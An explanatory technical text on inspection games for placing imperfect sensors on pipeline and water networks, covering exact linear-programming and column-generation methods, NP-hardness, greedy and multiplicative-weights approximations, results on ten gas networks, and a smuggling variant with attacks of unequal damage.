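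Keeping sensors apart when their monitoring sets overlap is not always the best policy. For example, a network has three junctions, v1, v2 and v3, joined in a triangle by pipes e12, e13 and e23, and a sensor at either end of a pipe can watch it. A fourth node, v4, watches a separate pipe, e4. The defender has two sensors, each with a detection rate of 0.8 on every pipe it watches, and faces one attack. Keeping the sensors apart means leaving one at v4 every day and rotating the other around the triangle. Each pipe in the triangle is then unwatched on a third of the days, and an attack on it escapes detection with probability (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.467.

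The defender can do better by sometimes putting both sensors in the triangle. One pipe then has two sensors, which is wasteful, but no pipe in the triangle is without one. The equilibrium schedule does this on 5 days out of 21:

| Placement | Probability | e12 escapes | e13 escapes | e23 escapes | e4 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 5/21 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| v1 and v4 | 5/21 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
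| v2 and v4 | 5/21 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| v3 and v4 | 6/21 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.390 |

The defender inspects v1 and v2 with probability 10/21 each, v3 with probability 6/21 and v4 with probability 16/21. A different list has the same inspection probabilities. It inspects v1 and v3 together with probability 5/21, v1 and v4 with 5/21, v2 and v4 with 10/21, and v3 and v4 with 1/21. Under that list, an attack on e13 escapes with probability 0.543. The method of the previous section first chooses inspection probabilities and then builds any list that produces them, so it could end up with a schedule 39 per cent worse than the best one.

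### The attacker's side stays simple

A second attack does not change the first one's chance of success, so marginal probabilities still suffice to describe the attacker's strategy. Let a(e) be the probability that the attacker hits component e, and let m now be the number of components in the whole network. These m probabilities describe a possible attack strategy if each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most b2. Bahamondes and Dahan use the algorithm from their earlier game to turn any such numbers into at most m + 1 attack plans.

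This greatly reduces the computation. The largest set of components, on the gas network of Texas, has 6,762 pipelines, of which the attacker can hit 136 at once. The number of possible attack plans has 288 digits, but 6,762 probabilities are enough to describe the attacker's strategy.

### A smaller linear program

The full linear program has one constraint for every attack plan. Bahamondes and Dahan replace it with a program that has m + 1 constraints, however many attacks there are. They presented this work at the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation under a new title, *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*.

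For a given placement strategy, let f(e) be the probability that an attack on component e goes undetected. It equals the sum of x(s) × u(s, e) over all placements s. The attacker's best response is to attack the b2 components with the highest f(e), so the defender wants to minimise the sum of the b2 largest values. The full program does this by including every set of b2 components, since any of them might be the attacker's best choice.

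A threshold gives the same sum with less computation. For any number g ≥ 0, let h(e) be the amount by which f(e) exceeds g, or 0 if it does not. Every f(e) is then at most g + h(e), so the values of any b2 components add up to at most b2 × g plus the sum of all the h(e). This bound is exact when g is the b2-th largest value, because each of the b2 largest values then equals g + h(e) and every other h(e) is 0.

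Suppose, for example, that the defender of the triangle network tosses a coin between "v1 and v2" and "v1 and v4". The escape probabilities are 0.12 for e12, 0.2 for e13 and 0.6 for each of e23 and e4. An attacker with three attacks can expect 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4 successes. With g = 0.2, the bound is 3 × 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4, also 1.4. A threshold of 0.6 would give 1.8, and one of 0.1 would give 1.42. The defender can therefore leave the choice of g to the linear program, which looks for the smallest bound anyway:

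minimise b2 × g + Σ over e of h(e)

subject to g + h(e) ≥ Σ over s of x(s) · u(s, e) for every component e,

Σ over s of x(s) = 1, and g, every h(e) and every x(s) ≥ 0.

At the optimum, g is the chance that the attacker's least promising attack succeeds, and h(e) is how much higher that chance is for an attack on e. The program's minimum is the value of the game. Bahamondes and Dahan derive the same program differently, by replacing the attacker's best-response problem with its dual.

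A solver also returns a dual value for each constraint. The dual value for component e is the rate at which the minimum rises as attacks on e become more likely to escape detection, and it equals a(e). If the attacker hits e with probability 0.3, raising the escape probability for e by 0.01 adds 0.003 to the expected number of undetected attacks.

On the Kentucky water network, the full program has about 20 million constraints for three attacks, while the smaller program has 493 regardless of the number of attacks. The earlier limit of 493 placements for one attack therefore holds for any number of attacks.

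The derivation does not depend on where the escape probabilities come from, so the same program works if accuracy depends on the sensor. In that case, u(s, e) is calculated from λ instead of p.

### Adding placements one at a time

The smaller program still has a variable for every placement. Column generation, a standard method for linear programs with too many variables to list, starts with a few placements and adds others only when they would help:

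1. Solve the program using only the placements on the current list.
2. Read off the attack probabilities a(e) from the dual prices.
3. Among all possible placements, find the one that leaves the fewest undetected attacks against these probabilities.
4. If it leaves fewer than the value from step 1, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

For the triangle network with one attack, starting from a single placement, the method takes four rounds:

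| Round | Placement added to the list | Value with this list | Attack probabilities | Best placement against them | Undetected attacks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 and v2 | 1 | 1 for e4 | v1 and v4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | v1 and v4 | 0.6 | 1/2 each for e23 and e4 | v2 and v4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | v2 and v4 | 0.467 | 1/3 each for e13, e23 and e4 | v3 and v4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | v3 and v4 | 0.390 | 5/21 each for e12, e13 and e23, 6/21 for e4 | none does better | 0.390 |

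In each of the first three rounds, the attacker hits the pipes that the list protects worst, and the search finds a placement that covers them. Other placements tie for best in rounds 1 and 2, and the defender can add any of them. In round 4, sensors at v1 and v3 or at v2 and v3 would also leave 0.390 undetected attacks, but no fewer, so the method stops without adding either pair.

Stopping there is correct because the value with the current list is an upper bound on the value of the game and the result of the search is a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, the two strategies form an equilibrium. A defender who ran out of time after round 3 would know that the value was between 0.2 and 0.467.

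The method always ends because there are finitely many placements and only new ones can pass the test in step 4. Those already on the list cannot beat the current value. But Bahamondes and Dahan warn that the number of rounds could in principle grow exponentially with the size of the network.

The schedule from round 4 is also optimal against two or three attacks, because the attacker can double or triple all four attack probabilities without any exceeding 1. The value of the game then doubles or triples too. With four attacks, the attacker hits every pipe, and the defender does best to place both sensors in the triangle and none at v4, which leaves 1.44 attacks undetected on average.

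### Why finding the best placement is hard

Step 3 is the difficult one because, when monitoring sets overlap, the yield of a node depends on where the other sensors are. If the sets were disjoint, the defender would choose the b1 nodes with the highest yields. With the attack probabilities of round 4, a lone sensor at v2 detects 0.381 attacks on average. If v1 already has a sensor, one at v2 adds only 0.229, because the sensor at v1 already detects most attacks on e12. A sensor at v4 would add at least as much.

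Bahamondes and Dahan prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. This holds even if there is only one attack, all nodes have the same detection rate and at most two nodes watch each component.

The proof uses vertex cover, the classic hard problem of deciding, for a set of points joined by lines, whether k points can be chosen so that every line has at least one chosen end. In the sensor version, the points are nodes and the m lines are components, so a sensor at a node watches all the lines that meet there. The defender has k sensors, every detection rate is 1 − 1/(m + 1), and the attacker chooses each of the m lines with equal probability.

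If a vertex cover exists, the defender can put the sensors on it. Every line then has at least one sensor, and the attack escapes detection with probability at most 1/(m + 1). If no cover exists, every placement leaves some line without a sensor. The attacker hits that line with probability 1/m, so the attack escapes detection with probability at least 1/m, which is larger than 1/(m + 1). A fast method for finding the best placement would therefore quickly decide whether a cover exists.

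For the three lines of a triangle, the detection rate in this construction is 0.75 and the threshold is 1/4. With two sensors, the average escape probability is (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.19, which is below the threshold, and any two corners do form a cover. With one sensor, it is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, and no single corner is a cover.

The same construction shows that calculating the value of the game is also NP-hard, so a method that skips step 3 would not avoid the difficulty. If a cover exists, the defender can hold the value to 1/(m + 1) by using it every day. If none exists, the attacker can guarantee more than that by choosing a line at random.

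### Handling the product of miss probabilities

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers can often handle hard problems of moderate size. But the best solvers work with linear expressions, and the escape probability is a product with one factor for each sensor. Bahamondes and Dahan therefore write step 3 as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

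Let s(i) be 1 if the placement has a sensor at node vi and 0 if it does not. The s(i) can sum to at most b1. For each component e, the program goes through the nodes in order and keeps a running value u(e, i), the probability that an attack on e escapes the sensors at the first i nodes. It starts at 1, and after the last node it is the escape probability of e. If the next node watches e and has detection rate p, two constraints update the running value:

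u(e, i + 1) ≥ (1 − p) × u(e, i)

u(e, i + 1) ≥ u(e, i) − s(i + 1)

Without a sensor at the next node, s(i + 1) is 0 and the second constraint keeps the running value from falling. With a sensor there, the right side of the second constraint is at most 0, so the first constraint sets the limit and the value can fall to 1 − p times its previous level. The program minimises the sum of a(e) times the final running values, so each value that affects this sum falls to the limit that applies. If the next node does not watch e, the first constraint uses 0 in place of p and the value stays the same.

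With sensors at v1 and v2, the running value for e12 falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04. At v2, the two lower limits are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the larger one, 0.04, applies.

The number of variables and constraints grows with m × n. The German gas network, with 866 components and 638 nodes, needs about 550,000 running values, although most repeat the previous one because few nodes are near any given pipeline. The whole-number requirement is harder to handle than the problem's size. Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, and in that relaxed problem 0.8 of a sensor at a node with detection rate 0.8 gives the full reduction from 1 to 0.2. The relaxed answer therefore overstates what the sensors can achieve, and the solver has to rule out many combinations of nodes to prove which is best.

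### Results for ten gas networks

Bahamondes and Dahan tested the exact method on the gas networks of five European countries and five US states, using public maps. The components are pipelines, and the nodes are compressor stations and processing plants. The sensors are drones with infrared cameras, and each drone patrols around a node. A drone's monitoring set contains every pipeline that crosses a circle of radius 50 km around its node, and each node's detection rate is a random number between 0.5 and 1.

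The attacker can hit about 2 per cent of the pipelines. The defender has just enough drones to watch 80 per cent of the pipelines at once, except in Germany and France, where the figure is 70 and 57 per cent because the networks are so large. The commercial solver Gurobi solved all the programs on a laptop processor.

| Network | Nodes | Components | Sensors (b1) | Attacks (b2) | Value of the game | Share undetected | Time in seconds |
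|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 103 | 116 | 13 | 3 | 1.68 | 56% | 1.56 |
| California | 51 | 616 | 9 | 13 | 9.54 | 73% | 2.77 |
| New York | 47 | 1,731 | 7 | 35 | 27.07 | 77% | 8.95 |
| Louisiana | 196 | 2,680 | 11 | 54 | 39.67 | 73% | 209 |
| Poland | 256 | 309 | 16 | 7 | 4.31 | 62% | 466 |
| Oklahoma | 642 | 3,237 | 12 | 65 | 46.68 | 72% | 2,760 |
| Texas | 304 | 6,762 | 30 | 136 | 106.32 | 78% | 4,826 |
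| Italy | 302 | 349 | 21 | 7 | 4.01 | 57% | 9,601 |
| France | 828 | 964 | 25 | 20 | 15.16 | 76% | 15,645 |
| Germany | 638 | 866 | 23 | 18 | 12.85 | 71% | 22,569 |

The dissertation by Bahamondes Pizarro repeats all ten values and running times without change.

Random placement detects between 22 and 44 per cent of the attacks, depending on the network, even though the defender can watch most of the pipelines at once. On each network, any fixed placement of the same drones would leave more pipelines unwatched than the attacker has attacks, so an attacker who knew the placement could make every attack succeed.

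The values are weak evidence about the security of real gas networks. The detection rates are random numbers, not measurements, and the results include only one value per network, so they do not show how much a different draw would change it. The circles are also crude, because a drone is as likely to detect an attack on a pipeline that clips the edge of its circle as on one that runs past its base.

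The running times depend more on the number of nodes than on the number of components, as expected if the search for the best placement takes most of the time. Italy took twice as long as Texas, which has almost the same number of nodes but 19 times as many pipelines. The number of sensors probably matters too. Germany, with 23 sensors, took eight times as long as Oklahoma, which has 12 sensors and a similar number of nodes. Bahamondes and Dahan mention the pattern of overlaps as another possible factor.

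Experiments on the French network also varied the number of sensors while keeping the attacks at 20. The optimal schedules used 91 placements, out of about 4 × 10^47 possible with 25 sensors, so a defender could print and check the whole list. Finding an optimal schedule took more than four hours with 25 sensors, and the exact method was impractical with 30 or more.

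## Approximate placements for large networks

When the exact method is too slow, a defender can use a schedule that is slightly worse than the equilibrium but that a laptop can find in seconds or minutes. There are three main ways to find one. Cycling sensors over a set cover is the simplest and gives the shortest list of placements. Column generation with a greedy search has the smallest errors in most of the published tests. Multiplicative weights, which adjusts the attack probabilities round by round, handles large numbers of sensors best.

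### Covers and packings

A set cover is a set of nodes whose monitoring sets together contain every component. One network in Bahamondes and Dahan has four nodes and seven components. Node v1 monitors e1 and e2, v2 monitors e2 and e3, v3 monitors e3 to e7, and v4 monitors only e5. Suppose the defender has one sensor, with a detection rate of 0.8 at every node, and faces one attack.

No single node covers every component, but v1 and v3 together do, so the smallest cover has two nodes. If the defender places the sensor at v1 or v3 with equal probability, it monitors any given component with probability at least 0.5. An attack is then detected with probability at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and goes undetected with probability at most 0.6.

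The attacker can use a packing, which is a set of components chosen so that no node watches two of them. Here e1 and e4 form a packing, because only v1 watches e1 and only v3 watches e4. If the attacker chooses between these two with equal probability, the sensor watches the attacked component at most half the time, wherever it is placed. The attack therefore escapes with probability at least 0.6. The two bounds are equal, so 0.6 is the exact value of the game, and it can be found without solving a linear program.

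Dahan, Sela and Amin prove the general result for perfect sensors in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*. Let n* be the size of the smallest cover and m* the size of the largest packing. A defender who cycles b1 sensors over the cover has a sensor at each of its nodes with probability b1/n*. An attacker who spreads b2 attacks evenly over the packing hits each of its components with probability b2/m*, so each sensor detects at most b2/m* attacks on average. The share of attacks detected in equilibrium therefore lies between b1/n* and b1/m*. The upper limit assumes that b2 is at most m*, so that the attacks fit into the packing. If the sensors are imperfect but share one detection rate, both limits are multiplied by that rate.

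A packing is never larger than a cover, because no node can monitor two of the packing's components. When the two have the same size, the limits coincide and cycling over the cover is optimal. When they differ, the limits can be far apart. In the triangle network of the previous section, the smallest cover has three nodes, v4 and two of the three junctions. The largest packing has two components, e4 and one pipe from the triangle, since any two of the triangle's pipes meet at a junction. With two sensors at a rate of 0.8 and one attack, the upper limit on undetected attacks is 1 − 1.6/3 = 0.467 and the lower limit is 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. The exact value is 0.390.

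### The set-cover heuristic

McCann and Dahan turn this idea into a method for sensors of unequal accuracy and any number of attacks:

1. Find a smallest set cover.
2. Assign each component that several nodes of the cover watch to just one of them. Start with the node that has the largest monitoring set and give it everything it watches. Then do the same with the largest of the remaining sets, and so on.
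3. Treat the result as a network with disjoint monitoring sets, compute k* and cycle the sensors.
4. Score the schedule. Calculate the chance that an attack on each component escapes, counting every sensor that really watches it, and add up the b2 highest chances.

Step 2 favours the largest sets because, when monitoring sets are disjoint, unequal sizes make it harder for the attacker to spread the attacks. Step 4 is exact, so the defender knows what the schedule guarantees even though it may not be optimal. Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard, but McCann and Dahan note that solvers have found one for networks with more than 100,000 nodes and components.

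The test used the 420-node Kentucky water network. The attacker had one attack, and the defender had between one and ten sensors, with accuracies of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and so on down to 0.55. The smallest cover had 19 nodes. The worst-case number of undetected attacks was within 2 per cent of the value of the game in all ten cases. The method took 0.11 seconds, almost regardless of the number of sensors, while the time for exact column generation grew exponentially.

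The packing bound helps explain these small gaps. Dahan, Sela and Amin list what appears to be the same Kentucky network, with 420 nodes, a smallest cover of 19 and a largest packing of 18. The accuracies of the ten sensors add up to 7.75, so the cover guarantees a detection probability of 7.75/19 = 0.408 and the packing limits it to 7.75/18 = 0.431. The heuristic can therefore leave at most 4 per cent more undetected attacks than the equilibrium. For one sensor, the same calculation gives 0.3 per cent.

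The measured gap also grows with the number of sensors. McCann and Dahan explain that a defender with more sensors can coordinate them to protect components that several nodes monitor. The heuristic does not do this because it assigns each such component to a single node. Additional sensors also reduce the number of undetected attacks, so the same absolute loss becomes a larger percentage.

A test on one network with nearly equal cover and packing sizes favours the heuristic. On the triangle network, the heuristic cycles the two sensors over v1, v2 and v4. The pipe between v1 and v2 then escapes detection with probability 0.147, and each of the other three with probability 0.467, which is 20 per cent above the value of the game. A defender who computes the cover and packing sizes first will know how far the heuristic could fall short of the optimum.

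A defender who inspects the nodes of a cover under the 1/p rule detects each attack with probability at least b1 divided by the sum of 1/p over the cover, as long as no inspection probability exceeds 1. When detection rates vary between nodes, the cover with the smallest sum therefore gives the best guarantee, even if it contains more nodes than another cover. For example, two nodes with detection rates of 0.8 have a sum of 2.5, while a single node with a rate of 0.3 has a sum of 3.33, so the two-node cover is better.

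### Greedy search inside column generation

The cover heuristic fixes the nodes at the start. Column generation instead keeps adding placements that do well against the current attack probabilities, and most of its time goes on finding the best such placement. A greedy algorithm finds a good one much faster, and there are two natural versions:

- Forward greedy starts with no sensors. At each step it adds a sensor at the node where it would detect the most additional attacks, and it stops when b1 nodes have sensors.
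- Reverse greedy starts with a sensor at every node. At each step it removes the sensor whose loss would let the fewest additional attacks escape, and it stops when b1 are left.

Either can go wrong. Suppose that four pipes, e1 to e4, lie in a row. Node v1 watches e1 and e2, v2 watches e2 and e3, and v3 watches e3 and e4, all with a detection rate of 0.8. The attacker hits one pipe, choosing e2 or e3 with probability 0.3 each and e1 or e4 with probability 0.2 each. The table gives the expected number of undetected attacks:

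| | One sensor | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Forward greedy | v2: 0.52 | v2 and v1: 0.312 |
| Reverse greedy | v1: 0.60 | v1 and v3: 0.20 |
| Best placement | v2: 0.52 | v1 and v3: 0.20 |

Forward greedy picks v2 first because it is the best single node. This is a mistake when placing two sensors, since v1 and v3 together watch all four pipes. Reverse greedy removes v2 first because v1 and v3 already watch its pipes. This leaves the best pair, but it rules out the best placement for a single sensor.

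In each round of column generation, the defender runs the greedy algorithm and stops when the placement it finds improves on the current value by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. Bahamondes and Dahan prove that if the greedy placement never leaves more than α times as many undetected attacks as the best one, the final schedule leaves at most α times the value of the game plus ε. An earlier version of the method, by Guo and colleagues, continued until the greedy placement was already on the list. Bahamondes and Dahan show that this is unnecessary, and stopping earlier can save many rounds.

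The current value is an upper bound on the damage, as in the exact method, but the greedy search does not provide a matching lower bound. To get one, a defender can run the exact search once at the end, against the final attack probabilities.

### Curvature and the two guarantees

The size of α depends on how much sensors at different nodes detect the same attacks. A standard measure of this overlap is the curvature c. For each node, let r be the number of attacks that a sensor there adds when every other node already has a sensor, divided by the number it detects on its own. Then c is 1 minus the smallest value of r over all the nodes.

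With disjoint monitoring sets, the ratio is always 1 and c = 0. In the row of pipes, a sensor at v2 detects 0.48 attacks on its own but adds only 0.096 when v1 and v3 have sensors. Its ratio of 0.2 is the lowest of the three, so c = 0.8.

Reverse greedy leaves at most 1/(1 − c) times as many undetected attacks as the best placement. Bahamondes and Dahan take this result from work by Il'ev (2001) and from Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013), *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*. They then replace c, which changes with the attack probabilities, by a bound that depends only on the network:

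α ≤ 1/(1 − p)^d

Here p is the largest detection rate and d is the largest number of nodes that can watch one component (elsewhere, d is a detection probability). At p = 0.8 and d = 2, the bound is 1/0.2² = 25. Their proof also supports an exponent of d − 1, because when a sensor joins all the others, at most d − 1 of them can already be watching a component it watches. This lowers the bound to 5. In the row of pipes, the improved bound is exactly 1/(1 − c).

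Even a factor of 5 is useless there. The best placement of two sensors leaves 0.2 undetected attacks, so reverse greedy is guaranteed only to leave at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, which the defender could achieve with no sensors.

If c = 1, no fast algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP. The sensors are then perfect, so the best placement may leave no attacks undetected. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with a guarantee would have to find a perfect placement whenever one exists, which is as hard as the vertex cover problem. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies a greedy algorithm for a related problem, choosing items whose costs reinforce each other. It also finds that no general guarantee is possible, so it assumes bounded curvature.

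The guarantee for forward greedy concerns detections. It always detects at least a fraction f = (1 − e^(−c))/c of the attacks that the best placement would detect. This fraction falls from 1 at c = 0 to 0.632 at c = 1. In terms of undetected attacks, where U* is the number that the best placement leaves, forward greedy leaves at most

f × U* + (1 − f) × b2

Bahamondes and Dahan call this the weaker guarantee because of its second term. If the best placement leaves almost nothing undetected, forward greedy may leave many times as much undetected. The term arises because the algorithm starts with no sensors, when all b2 attacks succeed. Karaca, Tihanyi and Kamgarpour (2021) explain in *Performance guarantees of forward and reverse greedy algorithms* that any guarantee for a forward greedy algorithm has to refer to the value at the empty set, and any guarantee for a reverse one to the value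 at the full set.

But the forward guarantee is weaker only when the best placement detects nearly every attack. At c = 0.8, it is stronger than the reverse guarantee when the best placement misses more than about 7 per cent of attacks. In the row of pipes with two sensors, it limits the fraction of attacks missed to 0.449, compared with 1 for reverse greedy.

On the gas networks, where 56 to 78 per cent of attacks go undetected in equilibrium, the forward guarantee is much tighter than the network-based bound for reverse greedy. The forward guarantee carries over to column generation because the method stops only when the greedy placement cannot beat the current value by more than ε. Even with c = 1, the final schedule can therefore leave at most 10 to 29 per cent more attacks undetected than the equilibrium, depending on the network, plus ε. The reverse greedy bound is too loose to be useful,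 because the largest of the 638 random detection rates on the German network is usually above 0.999, which makes 1/(1 − p)^d exceed a million even at d = 2.

### Multiplicative weights

Column generation may need a very large number of rounds even with a greedy search. Multiplicative weights needs a number that the defender can calculate in advance. It works as follows:

1. Give all m components the same attack probability, b2/m.
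2. Use a greedy algorithm to find a placement that does well against these probabilities, and record it.
3. Multiply the attack probability of each component by e^(η × u), where u is the chance that an attack on it escapes this placement and η is a fixed positive number.
4. Multiply all the probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to b2 again. If any would be above 1, set it to 1 and adjust the factor for the rest.
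5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of rounds. The final schedule uses each placement with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it came up.

The four-node network with one sensor and one attack shows how this finds the coin toss. Let η = 0.693, so that the weight of an unwatched component doubles in step 3, while that of a component with a sensor of rate 0.8 grows by only 15 per cent. The first five rounds are:

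| Round | Probability of an attack on e1 or e2 | Probability of an attack on e3 to e7 | Best node for the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | v3 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.589 | v3 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.452 | v1 |
| 4 | 0.411 | 0.589 | v3 |
| 5 | 0.548 | 0.452 | v1 |

From then on, the sensor alternates between v3 and v1. Four of the first ten placements are at v1, so an attack on e1 goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. After 100 rounds, 49 placements are at v1 and the probability is 0.608, close to the optimal 0.6. As with cycling, the defender then draws each day's placement at random from the finished list.

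Step 4 matters when there are several attacks. Suppose the attacker has two attacks and step 3 gives four components the weights 1.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Scaling them all by 2/3 would make the first probability 1.2. The method therefore sets it to 1 and scales the other three to add up to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. Bahamondes and Dahan prove that this is the closest possible attack strategy in relative entropy, and that computing it takes time proportional to the number of components.

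This step is their main change to a method that Krause, Roper and Golovin applied to sensors in 2011. The older version keeps a weight for every attack plan, which is impossible when the number of plans has hundreds of digits. The new version keeps only the m marginal probabilities.

After at least 4 × b2² × ln(m/b2)/ε² rounds, with a suitable η, the schedule leaves at most α times the value of the game plus ε. (If the logarithm is less than 1, it counts as 1.) On the French network, with 964 components, 20 attacks and a tolerance of 0.964 attacks, the formula gives about 6,700 rounds. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds. The formula does not depend on the number of sensors, but each round takes longer if forward greedy has more sensors to place.

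### Errors and running times on the gas networks

Bahamondes and Dahan ran both methods, each with both greedy algorithms, on the same ten gas networks as the exact method. They set ε to a thousandth of the number of components. Each cell below gives the error, which is how far the worst-case number of undetected attacks exceeds the value of the game, followed by the running time in seconds:

| Network | Column generation, forward | Column generation, reverse | Multiplicative weights, forward | Multiplicative weights, reverse |
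|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.00%, 0.25 | 1.13%, 0.22 | 1.07%, 3.1 | 2.18%, 8.6 |
| California | 0.39%, 0.72 | 1.00%, 0.97 | 1.23%, 9.7 | 1.98%, 15 |
| New York | 0.32%, 3.5 | 0.67%, 4.3 | 1.07%, 24 | 1.15%, 39 |
| Louisiana | 0.79%, 33 | 1.39%, 37 | 0.85%, 58 | 1.75%, 332 |
| Poland | 0.82%, 1.3 | 4.14%, 1.3 | 1.27%, 12 | 5.36%, 51 |
| Oklahoma | 0.90%, 91 | 2.31%, 111 | 0.72%, 138 | 3.70%, 1,833 |
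| Texas | 0.41%, 508 | 0.44%, 478 | 0.84%, 148 | 1.05%, 358 |
| Italy | 1.44%, 2.6 | 4.91%, 2.7 | 1.26%, 19 | 6.60%, 64 |
| France | 1.02%, 40 | 2.36%, 34 | 1.05%, 49 | 3.82%, 341 |
| Germany | 0.93%, 24 | 3.07%, 19 | 1.16%, 41 | 4.08%, 265 |

Every error is below 7 per cent, and with forward greedy every error is at most 1.5 per cent. On the German network, the exact method took more than six hours, while column generation with forward greedy took 24 seconds and left only 0.12 more undetected attacks.

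The errors are percentages of undetected attacks, and would be larger as percentages of detections. The equilibrium schedule for Germany detects 5.15 of the 18 attacks on average. An error of 4.08 per cent means 0.52 more undetected attacks, which is a loss of about 10 per cent of the detections. Column generation with forward greedy loses about 2 per cent.

The tolerance is also large, at 6 to 9 per cent of the value of the game, which is more than any of the measured errors. Stopping early could therefore account for much of the error, and the tests do not show how much comes from the greedy search.

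Forward greedy did better than reverse greedy on every network, whichever method used it. The row of pipes shows the likely reason. Reverse greedy chooses its first removals while almost every other node still has a sensor, so it undervalues a node that covers many pipes if its neighbours cover them too. On the German network it has to remove 615 of the 638 sensors, and by the end most of those neighbours have lost theirs. Forward greedy makes only 23 choices, the first of them when sensors are scarce, as they will be in the final placement. Having fewer steps also makes it much faster inside multiplicative weights.

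Further tests on the French network varied the number of sensors. Where the exact method could also be run, the errors generally grew as sensors were added, but with forward greedy they stayed below 1.1 per cent. Column generation took longer as the number of sensors rose, while the running time of multiplicative weights changed little. With the most sensors, multiplicative weights with forward greedy was up to ten times faster than the other three combinations. No exact value is available for those cases, so the tests show only that the schedules based on forward greedy were better than those based on reverse greedy.

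The methods also differ in how many placements the defender has to manage. On the French network, greedy column generation used between 123 and 146, compared with 91 for the exact method. Multiplicative weights produced about 6,000, roughly one per round. A list this long has the same advantages and drawbacks as shuffling. The cover heuristic uses far fewer placements, no more than the number of nodes in the cover, which is 19 on the Kentucky network.

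A defender can shorten the list of 6,000 placements by solving the smaller linear program of the previous section once, with only those placements as variables. On the French network, the solution needs at most 965 of them, and its worst case is never higher than that of the original schedule. A cover schedule can also serve as a starting list. Column generation then improves it for as long as the defender has time, but makes the list longer.

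## Attacks of unequal damage, unknown opponents and the purchase of sensors

In the games so far, every attack does the same damage and the defender knows how many attacks to expect. Smuggling fits neither assumption. A kilogram of fentanyl is worth far more than a kilogram of cannabis, and customs officers do not know what a cartel will ship next week. McCann and Dahan (2025) allow for both complications and still solve the game with a short calculation, provided the monitoring sets are disjoint. A defender can also use the solution to decide which sensors to buy.

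### Damage and types

Each attack now has its own damage, which may be 0. In the smuggling version, an attack is a hidden bag of drugs, its damage is the price of the drugs, and a component is a hiding place with room for one bag. Damage doesn't depend on the component, so a bag is worth the same wherever the smuggler hides it. This assumption suits contraband better than pipelines, where the harm depends mostly on which pipe the attacker hits.

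The payoff is now the expected damage detected, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. If Di is the expected total damage of the attacks at node vi, the payoff is

Σ over nodes i of d(vi) × Di

The attacker must carry out every attack, because an attacker who wanted only to avoid detection could otherwise choose not to attack. This fixes the total damage, so detecting as much of it as possible is the same as letting as little as possible through.

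Neither side knows exactly which resources the other has. Game theorists call each possible set of resources a type. An attacker's type is a list of damages, and a defender's type is a list of accuracies. Each side knows its own type and the probabilities of the other's types, and the two types are independent. McCann and Dahan add attacks of damage 0 until there is one attack for each component, just as fictitious sensors of accuracy 0 fill the empty nodes.

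### Splitting the nodes into groups

The paper's example has the same five nodes as Example 2, with monitoring sets of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. Each side has one type. The attacker has sixteen attacks: three of damage 1, four of damage 4, five of damage 9, two of damage 10 and two of damage 12. Their total damage is 108.

The calculation starts from a base plan in which the attacks are ordered from least to most damaging, with the first five at v1, the next four at v2, and so on. The most damaging attacks therefore go to the smallest sets, where the defender has the weakest sensors or none. This plan puts damage of 11 at v1, 26 at v2, 37 at v3, 22 at v4 and 12 at v5.

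Algorithm 1 then splits the nodes into groups. It calculates the average damage over the first node, the first two nodes, the first three and so on, and ends the first group where the average is highest. If two averages tie, it takes the longer group. It then repeats the process with the remaining nodes:

| Last node of the group | Average starting from v1 | Average starting from v4 | Average starting from v5 |
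|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 11 | | |
| v2 | 18.5 | | |
| v3 | 24.67 | | |
| v4 | 24 | 22 | |
| v5 | 21.6 | 17 | 12 |

The groups are v1 to v3, v4 alone and v5 alone. Their target damages are their averages, 24.67, 22 and 12. In equilibrium, the expected damage at every node equals its group's target.

The attacker cannot simply use the base plan, because a defender who expected it would put the best sensor at v3. Evening out the damage within the first group removes this opportunity. The targets fall from one group to the next, because a later group with an average at least as high would have been part of the earlier one. The defender therefore wants the best sensors in the first group and the next best in the second.

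The defender has four real sensors, with accuracies 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.55. The three best cycle over v1 to v3, the fourth stays at v4, and v5 has none:

| Node | Detection probability | Expected damage | Expected damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.833 | 24.67 | 20.56 |
| v2 | 0.833 | 24.67 | 20.56 |
| v3 | 0.833 | 24.67 | 20.56 |
| v4 | 0.55 | 22 | 12.1 |
| v5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 108 | 73.8 |

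The defender detects about 73.8 of the 108. In general, the value is the sum of each sensor's accuracy times the target damage of its group.

The attacker's best response to these detection probabilities is to put an attack of damage 12 at v5, the next two at v4 and the rest anywhere in the first group, which makes the expected detected damage 73.8. Against these expected damages, the defender can detect at most 2.5 × 24.67 + 0.55 × 22 on average, which is also 73.8.

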